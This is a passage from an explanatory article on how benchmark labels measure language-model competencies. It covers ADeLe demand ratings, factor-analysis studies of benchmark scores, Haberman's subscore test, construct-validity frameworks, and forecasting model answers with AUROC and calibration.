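Every question requires some competencies besides the one on its label. A model has to read a logic puzzle before it can solve it, for example. Low demands on these other competencies do little harm because nearly every current model can meet them, but higher demands can cause wrong answers. The audit's findings are therefore most worrying for the civil service questions, which a model could get wrong because it reads poorly or lacks the necessary knowledge.

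The finding about time is harder to interpret. ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time, so the audit can't directly measure how much of it a question demands. It can show that questions are easy in other respects, such as those in TimeDial and TimeQA, which have low levels on all 18 scales. But two questions with the same levels on every scale could still differ greatly in how hard their dates and durations are to work out.

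The audit also depends on GPT-4o's ratings. Some benchmarks contributed few questions, such as LiveBench Reasoning with only 56. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks that were hard for models of GPT-4's level, so the 20 aren't a random sample.

The supplement in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues extends the analysis to 20 more benchmarks for "reasoning", including the mathematical ones described earlier. It covers both research that found language models can't reason and research that found they can. It also discusses two papers whose results, in Zhou and colleagues' view, mix up reasoning with the effects of task length and of whether the models worked through a problem before answering.

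Slightly different versions of LogiQA appear in several of these investigations. It is the source of the civil service questions in ADeLe's audit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, disabling deductive reasoning lowered the LogiQA score less than disabling any of four other abilities did. GPT-3.5 also improved on a related test when instructed to avoid logic. None of these results would be convincing alone, but the three methods have different weaknesses, so together they are a good reason not to treat a LogiQA score as a measure of logic only.

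### Wrong answers from a model that has the competency

A label can also mislead in the other direction, when a model has the competency but gets the question wrong.

Sometimes a model fails a question because it reaches a length limit before it finishes answering. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B reason before answering, with a limit of 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When it finished, it was right 100.0% of the time in the original wording and 99.6% in the other. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered these figures to 87.0% and 79.1%. Almost all of the model's failures came from the limit, but someone who saw only the lower figures might conclude that it was unreliable at ordering people.

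Both pairs of figures are useful. The lower ones are what a user with the same limit would get. The higher ones could be too favorable, since the problems the model didn't finish may have been the hardest for it.

The same issue affects comparisons between models. In ADeLe's tests, reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens, but the others could write only 2,000 and might have run out during a long calculation. This difference could explain some of the reasoning models' lead on logical and quantitative reasoning, although 2,000 tokens are enough for most of the questions.

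A model may also fail a question because it doesn't attempt the intended task. The oldest models in ADeLe's tests, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, which their developer hadn't trained to follow instructions, often repeated the question instead of answering it. Their very low scores on all 18 scales partly reflect this problem, so the scores are of little use for comparing the models' logic with their knowledge of science.

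In other cases a model seems to have the information but gives a different answer. Qwen3.5-9B tended to prefer one answer regardless of the problem, but when Jiang and Zhai examined its internal activity, they found that for short lines a simple statistical program could often read the correct answer from it. This suggests that something went wrong between working out the answer and giving it. It isn't proof, because information can be present in a model without affecting its answers.

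Finally, the model may lack a different competency that the question also requires. Moayeri and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking questions that each tested one skill. They took a single step from GPT-4o's solution, such as "The notes are B and E", and turned it into a question, "What are the notes?" They wrote 20 such questions for each of 60 skills and had each model answer every question five times.

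The researchers checked whether a model contradicted itself, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. They didn't check the answers against GPT-4o's, which were sometimes wrong, as in this example. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice scores were low, with a correlation of −0.675. Every model contradicted itself more than half the time when naming musical notes, telling where someone was looking, or listing objects.

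A low slice score together with frequent contradictions is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the skill. If the slice score is low but the answers are consistent, a weakness in another skill may be the cause. Moayeri and colleagues go further and say that a model with the skill will always be consistent. But a consistent model may still lack the skill, because it can make the same mistake five times.

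### Does another way of getting the answer count?

Someone might reply that none of this matters if the answers are right. A person who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 50 by 101 is also taking a shortcut, and most people would call that good arithmetic. It would be unreasonable to demand that a language model reason the way a person does.

A method can be unusual or quick and still count as using the competency. But a shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 also works for 1 to 200 with a small change, while remembering the answer 5,050 doesn't. A fair test is therefore whether the method keeps working on the other questions that the label covers.

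The shortcut for people at the ends of a line passes or fails this test depending on the label. It works for lines of any length, so a model that uses it can reliably identify which end someone is at. But it fails for two people in the middle, each of whom is in front of one person and behind another. A benchmark labelled "ordering" therefore also needs questions about the middle of the line.

In a more direct example, Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems by showing it the right answers, but left out the words "in front of" and "behind". Its accuracy reached 100% on problems that used the training words, but was between 54.5% and 56.4% on problems that used the omitted words, compared with 55.6% before training. Training gave the model a method that produced perfect answers only with particular words, which few people would call learning to order things.

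Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and agreement between different versions of a problem worked better. The model learned a method that works for more words than before, but only in shorter lines. Accuracy with "in front of" and "behind", which the model hadn't practiced, rose to 81.2% in the original wording and 75.1% in the other. But in lines of 256 people or more, its two answers to the same problem agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

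Almost no one could meet Jiang and Zhai's standard, which allows no mistakes at any length or in any wording. Someone who understands "in front of" would still make mistakes with 1,024 names. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance partly because people who know a language's grammar still make slips when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence.

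Jiang and Zhai take their terms from Chomsky, but they count every slip as a violation of their standard. That seems too harsh for very long lines, but slips on short lines are harder to excuse, since a person with a pencil could put eight people in order without much trouble. When Qwen3.5-27B had to answer without reasoning first, it gave matching answers on 95.0% of pairs with four people but only 79.0% with eight. It was almost always right when it could reason at length and finish, so the claim that it "can order people in a line" is roughly true when it has enough space to reason and false otherwise.

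## Are the competencies separate things in a language model?

A profile gives a model a separate score for each competency, but all the scores may reflect one underlying ability. If models that were better at counting were always better at tracking beliefs, by a predictable amount, a developer could work out one score from the other. To test for this, researchers give many tests to many models and look at which scores rise and fall together. This can't be learned from the labels, because people chose them by looking at the questions.

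### How factor analysis works

Suppose researchers give four tests to a large number of models and calculate the correlation between each pair.

| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Stories | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Algebra | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Stories | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

All the correlations are high, but the two math tests are closer to each other than to the reading tests. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors, that would produce such a table. It assumes that:

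> score on a test = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + error

Each loading measures how strongly the test depends on a factor. The error covers luck and anything specific to the test, such as its answer format. Scores and factors are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If all four tests have a loading of 0.83, every correlation should be 0.69, which is too low for the two math tests and too high for a math test and a reading test.

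Adding two narrower factors solves the problem. Suppose every test loads 0.8 on a general factor, the math tests also load 0.4 on a math factor, and the reading tests also load 0.4 on a reading factor. A math test and a reading test share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two math tests also share the math factor, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and brings their correlation to 0.80. A squared loading is the share of the differences between models' scores on a test that the factor accounts for. Here the general factor accounts for 64%, the narrower factor for 16% and error for the other 20%.

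The same table also fits a description with no general factor, in which a math ability and a reading ability correlate at 0.8 and every test has a loading of 0.894 on its own ability. Two math tests then correlate at 0.894 × 0.894, or 0.80, and a math test and a reading test correlate at 0.80 × 0.8, or 0.64. The data can't show which description is right, so one paper may report a general factor and another may report two related abilities from identical results.

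Researchers also have to name the factors from a factor analysis themselves. They look at which tests have high loadings on a factor and choose a name that seems to fit those tests.

### Three factors, two or eight

Several groups have applied these methods to language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used results from the HELM benchmark. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues ran their own tests for *From Benchmarks to Skills* (July 2025). In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, pooled results on benchmarks created since 2023.

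The figures for Ilić and Gignac come from Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors, which account for 82% of the differences between models |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, mostly on MMLU subjects | A general factor, which accounts for 66%, and a narrower one |
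| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight published scores | A general component, which accounts for about half, and a doubtful second one |

Burnell labelled each HELM task with its main competency, which makes it possible to compare the labels with the factors. One version of the analysis assigned 26 of the 27 tasks to a single factor each:

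| Factor | Tasks | Labels on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 9 | 6 reasoning, 1 comprehension, 1 knowledge, 1 mixed |
| Comprehension | 13 | 8 comprehension, 3 reasoning, 2 knowledge |
| Language modelling (predicting the next word) | 4 | 4 language modelling |

The labels match the factors for 18 of the 26 tasks, which supports broad categories such as reasoning and comprehension. Narrower ones have less support, because mathematical, inductive and abstract reasoning all fell under one factor. bAbI, a set of simple simulated stories, was labelled "deductive reasoning" but fell under the same factor as the comprehension tasks.

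The paper's best evidence that the abilities differ comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). If both scores measured a single ability, they would have moved in the same direction.

However, the three-factor model fits the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The sample also included only 29 language models, 17 of them from OpenAI or Cohere, so the factors may partly reflect how those two companies train their models.

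Based on a theory of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge, but they couldn't get a model with this structure to fit. The model that fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability".

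Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using two conventional rules about how much variation the factors should account for. Language models then proposed names based on the tasks with the highest loadings. Some factors are well defined, such as the one for long documents, on which eight reading and summarizing tasks have loadings of at least 0.79. Others are much weaker. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so this factor accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores on even its most typical task.

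Some tasks also loaded on unexpected factors. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, loads 0.46 on specialized knowledge and 0.39 on precision. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, loads 0.64 on a factor that mostly concerns grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

The eight factors were fairly stable, and all reappeared in nearly the same form when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random. But this doesn't show that a model's eight abilities are independent. The method assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so it would have produced such factors even if the abilities were closely related.

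Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation. Unlike factor analysis, a related method, it doesn't separate out the errors specific to each test. The benchmarks with large weights in the main component all had positive weights, so models that score high on this component tend to do better on all of those benchmarks.

The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers to complete tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what one company had chosen to work on more than a recognizable competency.

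### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to be better at most things, which alone could produce a general factor. Kearns argues that earlier studies mistook size for an ability, and tested this on the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and dates.

The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up the features of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. After Kearns subtracted the effect of model size from each score, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Model size therefore explains part of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

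Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which makes two changes to ordinary factor analysis. It adds size as a cause of each capability:

> capability = (weight × logarithm of the number of parameters) + remainder

It also puts the scores on a new scale, because the same gain is harder near 100%:

> new score = log((accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy))

On a task with two options, a rise from 75% to 79% adds 0.3 to the new score, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.7.

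Each version has five factors. The table shows how the largest ones divide the variation that the tasks share:

| Version | Largest factors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72%, 16% |
| New scale only | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| New scale and model size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the full version, the largest factor covers simple tasks such as counting objects and reading dates, and it begins to rise in fairly small models. A second covers sarcasm, humor and judgments about causes, and begins to rise in larger models. The third covers keeping track of a series of changes and appears mostly in the largest models.

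Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. The table doesn't support this, because the new scale had already split the dominant factor before Kearns added size to the analysis. Kearns's factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them, as in the example with four tests.

Kearns also tested the new model's predictions by leaving out one task at a time, estimating the language models' capabilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the highest 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new model was better than the principal-components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, about when someone could have visited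 a place, accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

The sample of 4,395 models is also less varied than its size suggests. Kearns removed only models with missing results, whereas Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept 591 because many were nearly the same.

### When is a separate score worth reporting?

Even when two competencies differ, they are not worth scoring separately if the scores are too noisy to show the difference. School tests have the same problem when they report a pupil's marks for algebra and geometry as well as a total. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a part score, such as the algebra mark, only if it predicts the pupil's true score on that part better than the total does.

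The true part score is what a test-taker would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Haberman compares the two predictions by the share of the variation in true part scores that each accounts for:

> prediction from the part score = reliability of the part score
>
> prediction from the total = (true correlation)² × reliability of the total

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. The true correlation is the correlation the part score and the total would have if luck affected neither.

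Suppose a benchmark's total has a reliability of 0.95 and its counting score, which rests on fewer questions, has a reliability of 0.70.

| True correlation | Prediction from the total | Prediction from the counting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9² × 0.95 = 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.8² × 0.95 = 0.61 | 0.70 |

At a true correlation of 0.9, a model's total score is a better guide to how well it counts than its counting score is. The two are equally good at about 0.86, and at 0.8 the counting score is better.

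Adding questions can change the result. Doubling the number of counting questions would raise the counting score's reliability from 0.70 to 0.82. The counting score would then be better than the total even at a true correlation of 0.9, where a perfectly reliable total would reach only 0.81. Haberman also considered combining the two scores, which, with the right weights, is at least as good as using either alone.

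### The answer depends on which models are compared

Suppose that, in a group of models of similar size, scores for counting and tracking beliefs have a correlation of only 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10 points each. Researchers then add an equal number of much larger models, with the same correlation and spread, that average 40 points higher on both skills. The correlation across all the models is 0.84 because most of the variation now comes from the gap between small and large models, even though the correlation among models of similar size is still 0.2.

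Epoch AI warns that mixing old and new models also raises the correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

A wider range of models has two opposite effects on Haberman's test. It raises the true correlation, which favors the total. It also makes the part score more reliable, which favors the part score, because the real differences between models grow while the amount of luck stays the same. Suppose that among similar models the true counting scores have a standard deviation of 11 points and the true totals have one of 8. The table shows the effect of adding a second group that scores 40 points higher on both.

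| Models | True correlation | Prediction from the total | Prediction from the counting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in size | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Small and large mixed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the mixed group, the counting score is no more useful than the total. Someone choosing between two similar models would still learn more from the counting score than from the total, so researchers should run the test on the kind of models people will compare.

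### Can researchers define competencies in advance?

Zhou and colleagues, who developed the ADeLe scales, object to factor analysis because its results can change whenever someone adds new models. They point out that, within a short time, Burnell and colleagues found different factors than Ilić and Gignac did.

Their example isn't clean, because those two studies also used different tests and different versions of factor analysis. The objection is still sound in principle, as the example with small and large models shows.

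ADeLe's scales come from written definitions, so new models can't change them. To show that two scales are distinct, Zhou and colleagues look for questions that demand a lot of one competency and little of the other. They would call two scales redundant only if no such question could exist.

For example, a question about what follows from a chain of statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" may be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for mind modelling.

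Zhou and colleagues calculated the rank correlations between the demand levels across all 16,108 questions. Most were low or moderate, and only two exceeded 0.8. Both involved the scale for forming concepts and analogies, which also correlated strongly with logical reasoning and with the scales for monitoring one's own thinking. Everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences correlated negatively with many other scales, especially quantitative and logical reasoning. Atypicality and volume correlated highly with many of the others, probably because hard questions also tend to be unusual and long.

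Two scales with a correlation of 0.8 can still be distinct, since the correlation may only reflect how rarely benchmark writers produce questions that demand one without the other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that future versions of their battery need more carefully selected questions, so that high demands don't always occur together.

But these correlations describe questions, while factor analysis describes models. Someone could write questions about French history that need no knowledge of German history, and vice versa, which would show that the two demands are separate. Each language model might still know about as much of one as of the other, because the same training texts cover both. Separate demands let researchers look for separate abilities, but they don't show that models have them. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predicted models' answers about as well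 as the full set.

### One ability or many that improve together?

High correlations between competency scores do not show that there is only one ability. Height and weight are correlated in people, but dieting can change a person's weight without changing their height.

Epoch AI describes two ways a general component could arise, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

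The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics, so the work on coding apparently didn't fully carry over to mathematics. Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though developers might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

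A better test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers haven't worked on. If its scores still followed the general component, that would favor the deep world. Epoch AI sees two difficulties with this. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make such exceptions seem more common than they are.

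A controlled training experiment, like the one with legal texts described earlier, would test more directly whether the skills are separate. If training two copies of a model on different material improved counting in one and belief tracking in the other, the two skills would be separable in that model, even if they correlate closely on leaderboards.

### What does it mean for a model to have a competency?

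These arguments assume that researchers know what they mean by a word such as "reasoning". Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't make this clear. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these, leaving 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

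| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Phenomena defined as a combination of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Papers that compare the benchmark with others for a similar phenomenon | 35.2% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Benchmarks that choose at least some items because they are easy to obtain | About 39% |

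The review left out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences. One expert assessed most of the papers alone. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a combined ability separately. They also suggest testing other skills the questions require, such as following a strict answer format, so that researchers can distinguish failures in those skills from failures in the ability being measured. For GSM8K, which its developers say requires both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, Bean and colleagues recommend labelling how much of each skill every problem demands, as ADeLe does.

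Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks what such a definition should look like. The paper compares three positions from the philosophy of psychology, which would treat a score for tracking beliefs differently:

- **Causal:** the model must contain something that tracks beliefs, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.
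- **Inferential:** the evidence must justify whatever people conclude from the score or use it for.
- **Nomological:** the score must relate to other scores in the way that a theory of belief tracking predicts.

Freiesleben considers the causal position too demanding, because researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow operations, such as addition, and not for abilities as broad as reasoning. Kim and colleagues had a similar aim when they tried to disable individual abilities, and their results were weak. Freiesleben also objects that the inferential position offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

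That leaves the nomological position, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. A nomological network describes how a competency relates to particular tasks and to other competencies. Freiesleben proposes specifying this network before writing any questions. To measure reasoning, researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine the results into a score.

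They would also check that reasoning correlates with abilities the theory connects to it, such as working memory (convergent validity), and not with abilities the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence (discriminant validity). If a check fails, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

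Freiesleben suggests using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence as the initial map. The theory places narrow tasks under broad abilities, and the broad abilities under a general factor. People who hear that a model is good at reasoning will expect the same of it as they would of a person with that ability. Starting from the human theory keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one, and researchers can revise the map if language models turn out to be organized differently.

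Kearns, who also worked on Bean and colleagues' review, thinks human categories are the wrong place to start. Unlike people, models may have trained on copies of the test, and their scores can be partly predicted from a number like a parameter count. Kearns would instead derive the abilities from the models' results. Ilić and Gignac could not fit the human categories, which supports this view, although they had only the leaderboard's tests to work with. But abilities derived this way depend on the choice of models, and someone still has to name them, usually with words borrowed from human psychology.

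Freiesleben's test of discriminant validity would also be very hard to pass with ordinary leaderboard data, where nearly all benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between those from different categories. If reasoning and emotional intelligence had to be uncorrelated, the benchmarks for both would probably fail, however good they were. Kearns uses a weaker standard, that tests of the same ability correlate more closely than tests of different ones. Epoch AI's benchmarks meet it by a small margin, with a median correlation of 0.79 within a category.

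## Do the labels predict how a model answers new questions?

Overlapping competencies can still be worth labelling if the labels help predict a model's answers. If "counting" correctly describes what a set of questions requires, a model's record on those questions should help predict how it will do on counting questions it has never seen. If the label is arbitrary, the record shouldn't help much. Checking these predictions against the model's answers can show that a label doesn't fit the model, even when all the annotators agree on it.

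### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a program forecasts the chance that a model will answer each of five new questions correctly.

| Question | Forecast | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right |
| 2 | 80% | Right |
| 3 | 60% | Wrong |
| 4 | 50% | Right |
| 5 | 20% | Wrong |

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher forecast in all of them except the pair of questions 3 and 4. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

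Only the order of the forecasts affects AUROC. Halving all five would leave it at 0.83, although the forecasts would then be far too low. Calibration error measures the size of such errors. It is calculated by grouping questions with similar forecasts, comparing each group's average forecast with the share the model got right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group. For example, suppose 100 questions have an average forecast of 85% and the model gets 75 right, while 300 others have an average forecast of 35% and it gets 105 right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 2.5 points, or 0.025.

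A useful forecast needs to do well on both calibration and AUROC. If a model answers 71% of questions correctly, a program that forecasts a 71% chance of success on every question has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

### Forecasts from ADeLe's ratings

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions with a series of tests, such as whether the level for logical reasoning is above 2, and bases its prediction on how often the model answered similar questions correctly. The forest received 19 numbers for each question (the 18 demand levels and unguessability) but not the question itself.

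They compared it with two programs that used the question's text. One was a random forest that received an average of numbers representing the words' meanings. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which they trained further to predict from a question whether the model being tested would answer it correctly.

The table gives the AUROC of each program, with its calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

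| Test questions | 19 ratings | Word meanings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama did as well as the ratings, but training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. Training the forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the computation GPT-4o used to rate the questions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better than either alternative.

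The forecasts for reasoning models worsened the most on new benchmarks. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which meant the forest had few failures by strong models to train on. They also note that some benchmarks, such as the one on chemistry, have combinations of demands that rarely occur in the others.

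GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks when the ratings of the questions were its own. It was still the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.88, when Zhou and colleagues used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead. So the result is probably not due only to GPT-4o giving high ratings to questions it found hard itself.

The figure of 0.84 for familiar tasks is less impressive than it looks, because some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one task and 30 of 100 on another. Forecasting 90% for every question in the first task and 30% for every question in the second gives an AUROC of 0.81, without distinguishing between questions in the same task. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that forecasts the model's overall accuracy for every question, which always has an AUROC of 0.5. A baseline that used the model's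 accuracy on each task would have been harder to beat.

Nobody can use that standard for a task the model hasn't tried, so the results on new tasks are better evidence. But many of the new tasks closely resembled tasks in the training data. The battery includes 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro and three versions of the same puzzle about people who lie. The strictest of the three tests leaves out whole benchmarks, and the AUROC on that test was 0.75.

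### How much do many competencies add to one difficulty rating?

A forecast could succeed because the ratings identify particular competencies, or just because they identify hard questions. Zhou and colleagues report forecasts from smaller sets of ratings and from other kinds of labels in their supplement. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
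|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's level | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bloom's level and the difficulty rating | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

For the last three rows, the supplement's captions appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks, and the table corrects for this.

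Ratings of atypicality, volume and unguessability don't describe reasoning or knowledge, but on familiar tasks they predict a model's answers fairly well by themselves. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that popular benchmarks partly measure things they aren't supposed to. Removing these three ratings makes little difference to the predictions, probably because long and unusual questions also tend to rate high on other scales.

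The six most useful ratings are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, logical reasoning, forming concepts, finding the relevant information and knowing what one knows. Zhou and colleagues chose them using results from the whole battery, so the benchmarks treated as new had already influenced the choice. The most useful ratings differ between model families. Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but isn't among the top ten for the DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

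Zhou and colleagues got the single difficulty rating by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was, from 1 to 5, which worked better than giving it a written rubric for difficulty. The full set of 19 ratings scored higher than the single rating by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Guessing scores 0.5, so on new benchmarks the single rating achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing.

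The results behind that average differ widely between models. For GPT-4o, all 19 ratings together predicted performance on new benchmarks much better than the single rating did (0.83 against 0.73). For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single rating was slightly better.

The comparison also puts the single rating at a slight disadvantage, because the rating has only five levels and doesn't separately record how easy a question is to guess. Comparing against a forecast from difficulty and unguessability together would better show what the competencies add.

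Some scales predict very little by themselves. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which that scale had the highest level, or tied for it, and checked whether models gave fewer right answers as the level rose. They did on every scale except spatial reasoning, but the relationship was weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and the social sciences. A high mind-modelling rating, such as the 4 that the question about Sally and the milk would probably get, therefore helps little in predicting whether a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak relationships to the benchmarks, which contain few questions that demand these competencies. If they are right, better questions could show a stronger relationship.

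Less accurate ratings led to worse forecasts. With ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed less with people than GPT-4o did, the AUROC was 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71 in the three settings. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, it was within 0.01 of the original results. GPT-4o's ratings were fairly stable. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the average agreement (r_WG) with the first ratings was 0.92, but 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

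### Forecasts from the ability profile

The random forest doesn't use a model's ability scores, so its success supports the ratings more than the profiles. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles with a formula that compares each ability with the matching demand. For each of the 18 scales, the formula calculates the chance of a correct answer from the logistic curve described earlier, with *k* set to 1. It then adds the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth value and combines all 19 into one forecast. The best version used an average that gives extra weight to low values, since one serious weakness can cause a wrong answer.

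This version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, both clearly worse than the forest's results on familiar tasks. The ability scores came from the same questions used to test the formula, so it would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

Part of the 0.76 also comes from the demand levels alone. If every model had the same profile, the formula would still give lower forecasts for more demanding questions, and those forecasts would often be right. Forecasting one model's answers from another model's profile would show how much the individual profile contributes, as it would for the 35 mathematical abilities described earlier.

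### Choosing a model for each question

Someone with access to several models can use their profiles to decide which one should answer a question. Moayeri and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each skill a question required, they calculated every model's accuracy on the other questions labelled with that skill. They then averaged each model's accuracies, giving more weight to skills with fewer questions because those are usually more specific. A skill with 100 questions counted ten times as much as one with 1,000. They gave the question to the model with the highest average.

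Across all 12 benchmarks, this raised accuracy by about 3 points compared with using any single model for every question. On MMLU-Pro, the gain was 3.5 to 6.8 points, depending on the comparison model.

Sending each benchmark's questions to the model that did best on it would also have raised the overall score, because Claude was best on the chart benchmark and GPT-4o on the one with images that models often misread. This simpler rule might have achieved some of the gain, but it can't explain the gain on MMLU-Pro, which is a single benchmark. But MMLU-Pro already sorts its questions into subjects such as law and chemistry, and Gemini was weak in law and strong in science. A comparison with choosing a model by subject would have shown how much the skill labels add to the subject labels.

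Moayeri and colleagues also split each slice into text-only questions from MMLU-Pro and questions from the benchmarks with images. Each model's slice scores in the two groups correlated at 0.79 or higher, so a model was usually weak at the same skills in both formats.

This result may mean that each model's particular strengths carry over from images to text, or that some skills are hard for every model in both formats. Comparing the gaps between the models' scores on each skill, instead of the raw scores, would distinguish these explanations. The experiment with choosing models already does something like this, because a skill that is equally hard for all three models is no reason to choose one over another.

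### Choosing which questions to ask

Demand ratings could also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. If two questions make the same demands, a model that gets one right will probably get the other right too, so there may be no need to ask both. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to estimate a model's total score from a small sample of questions.

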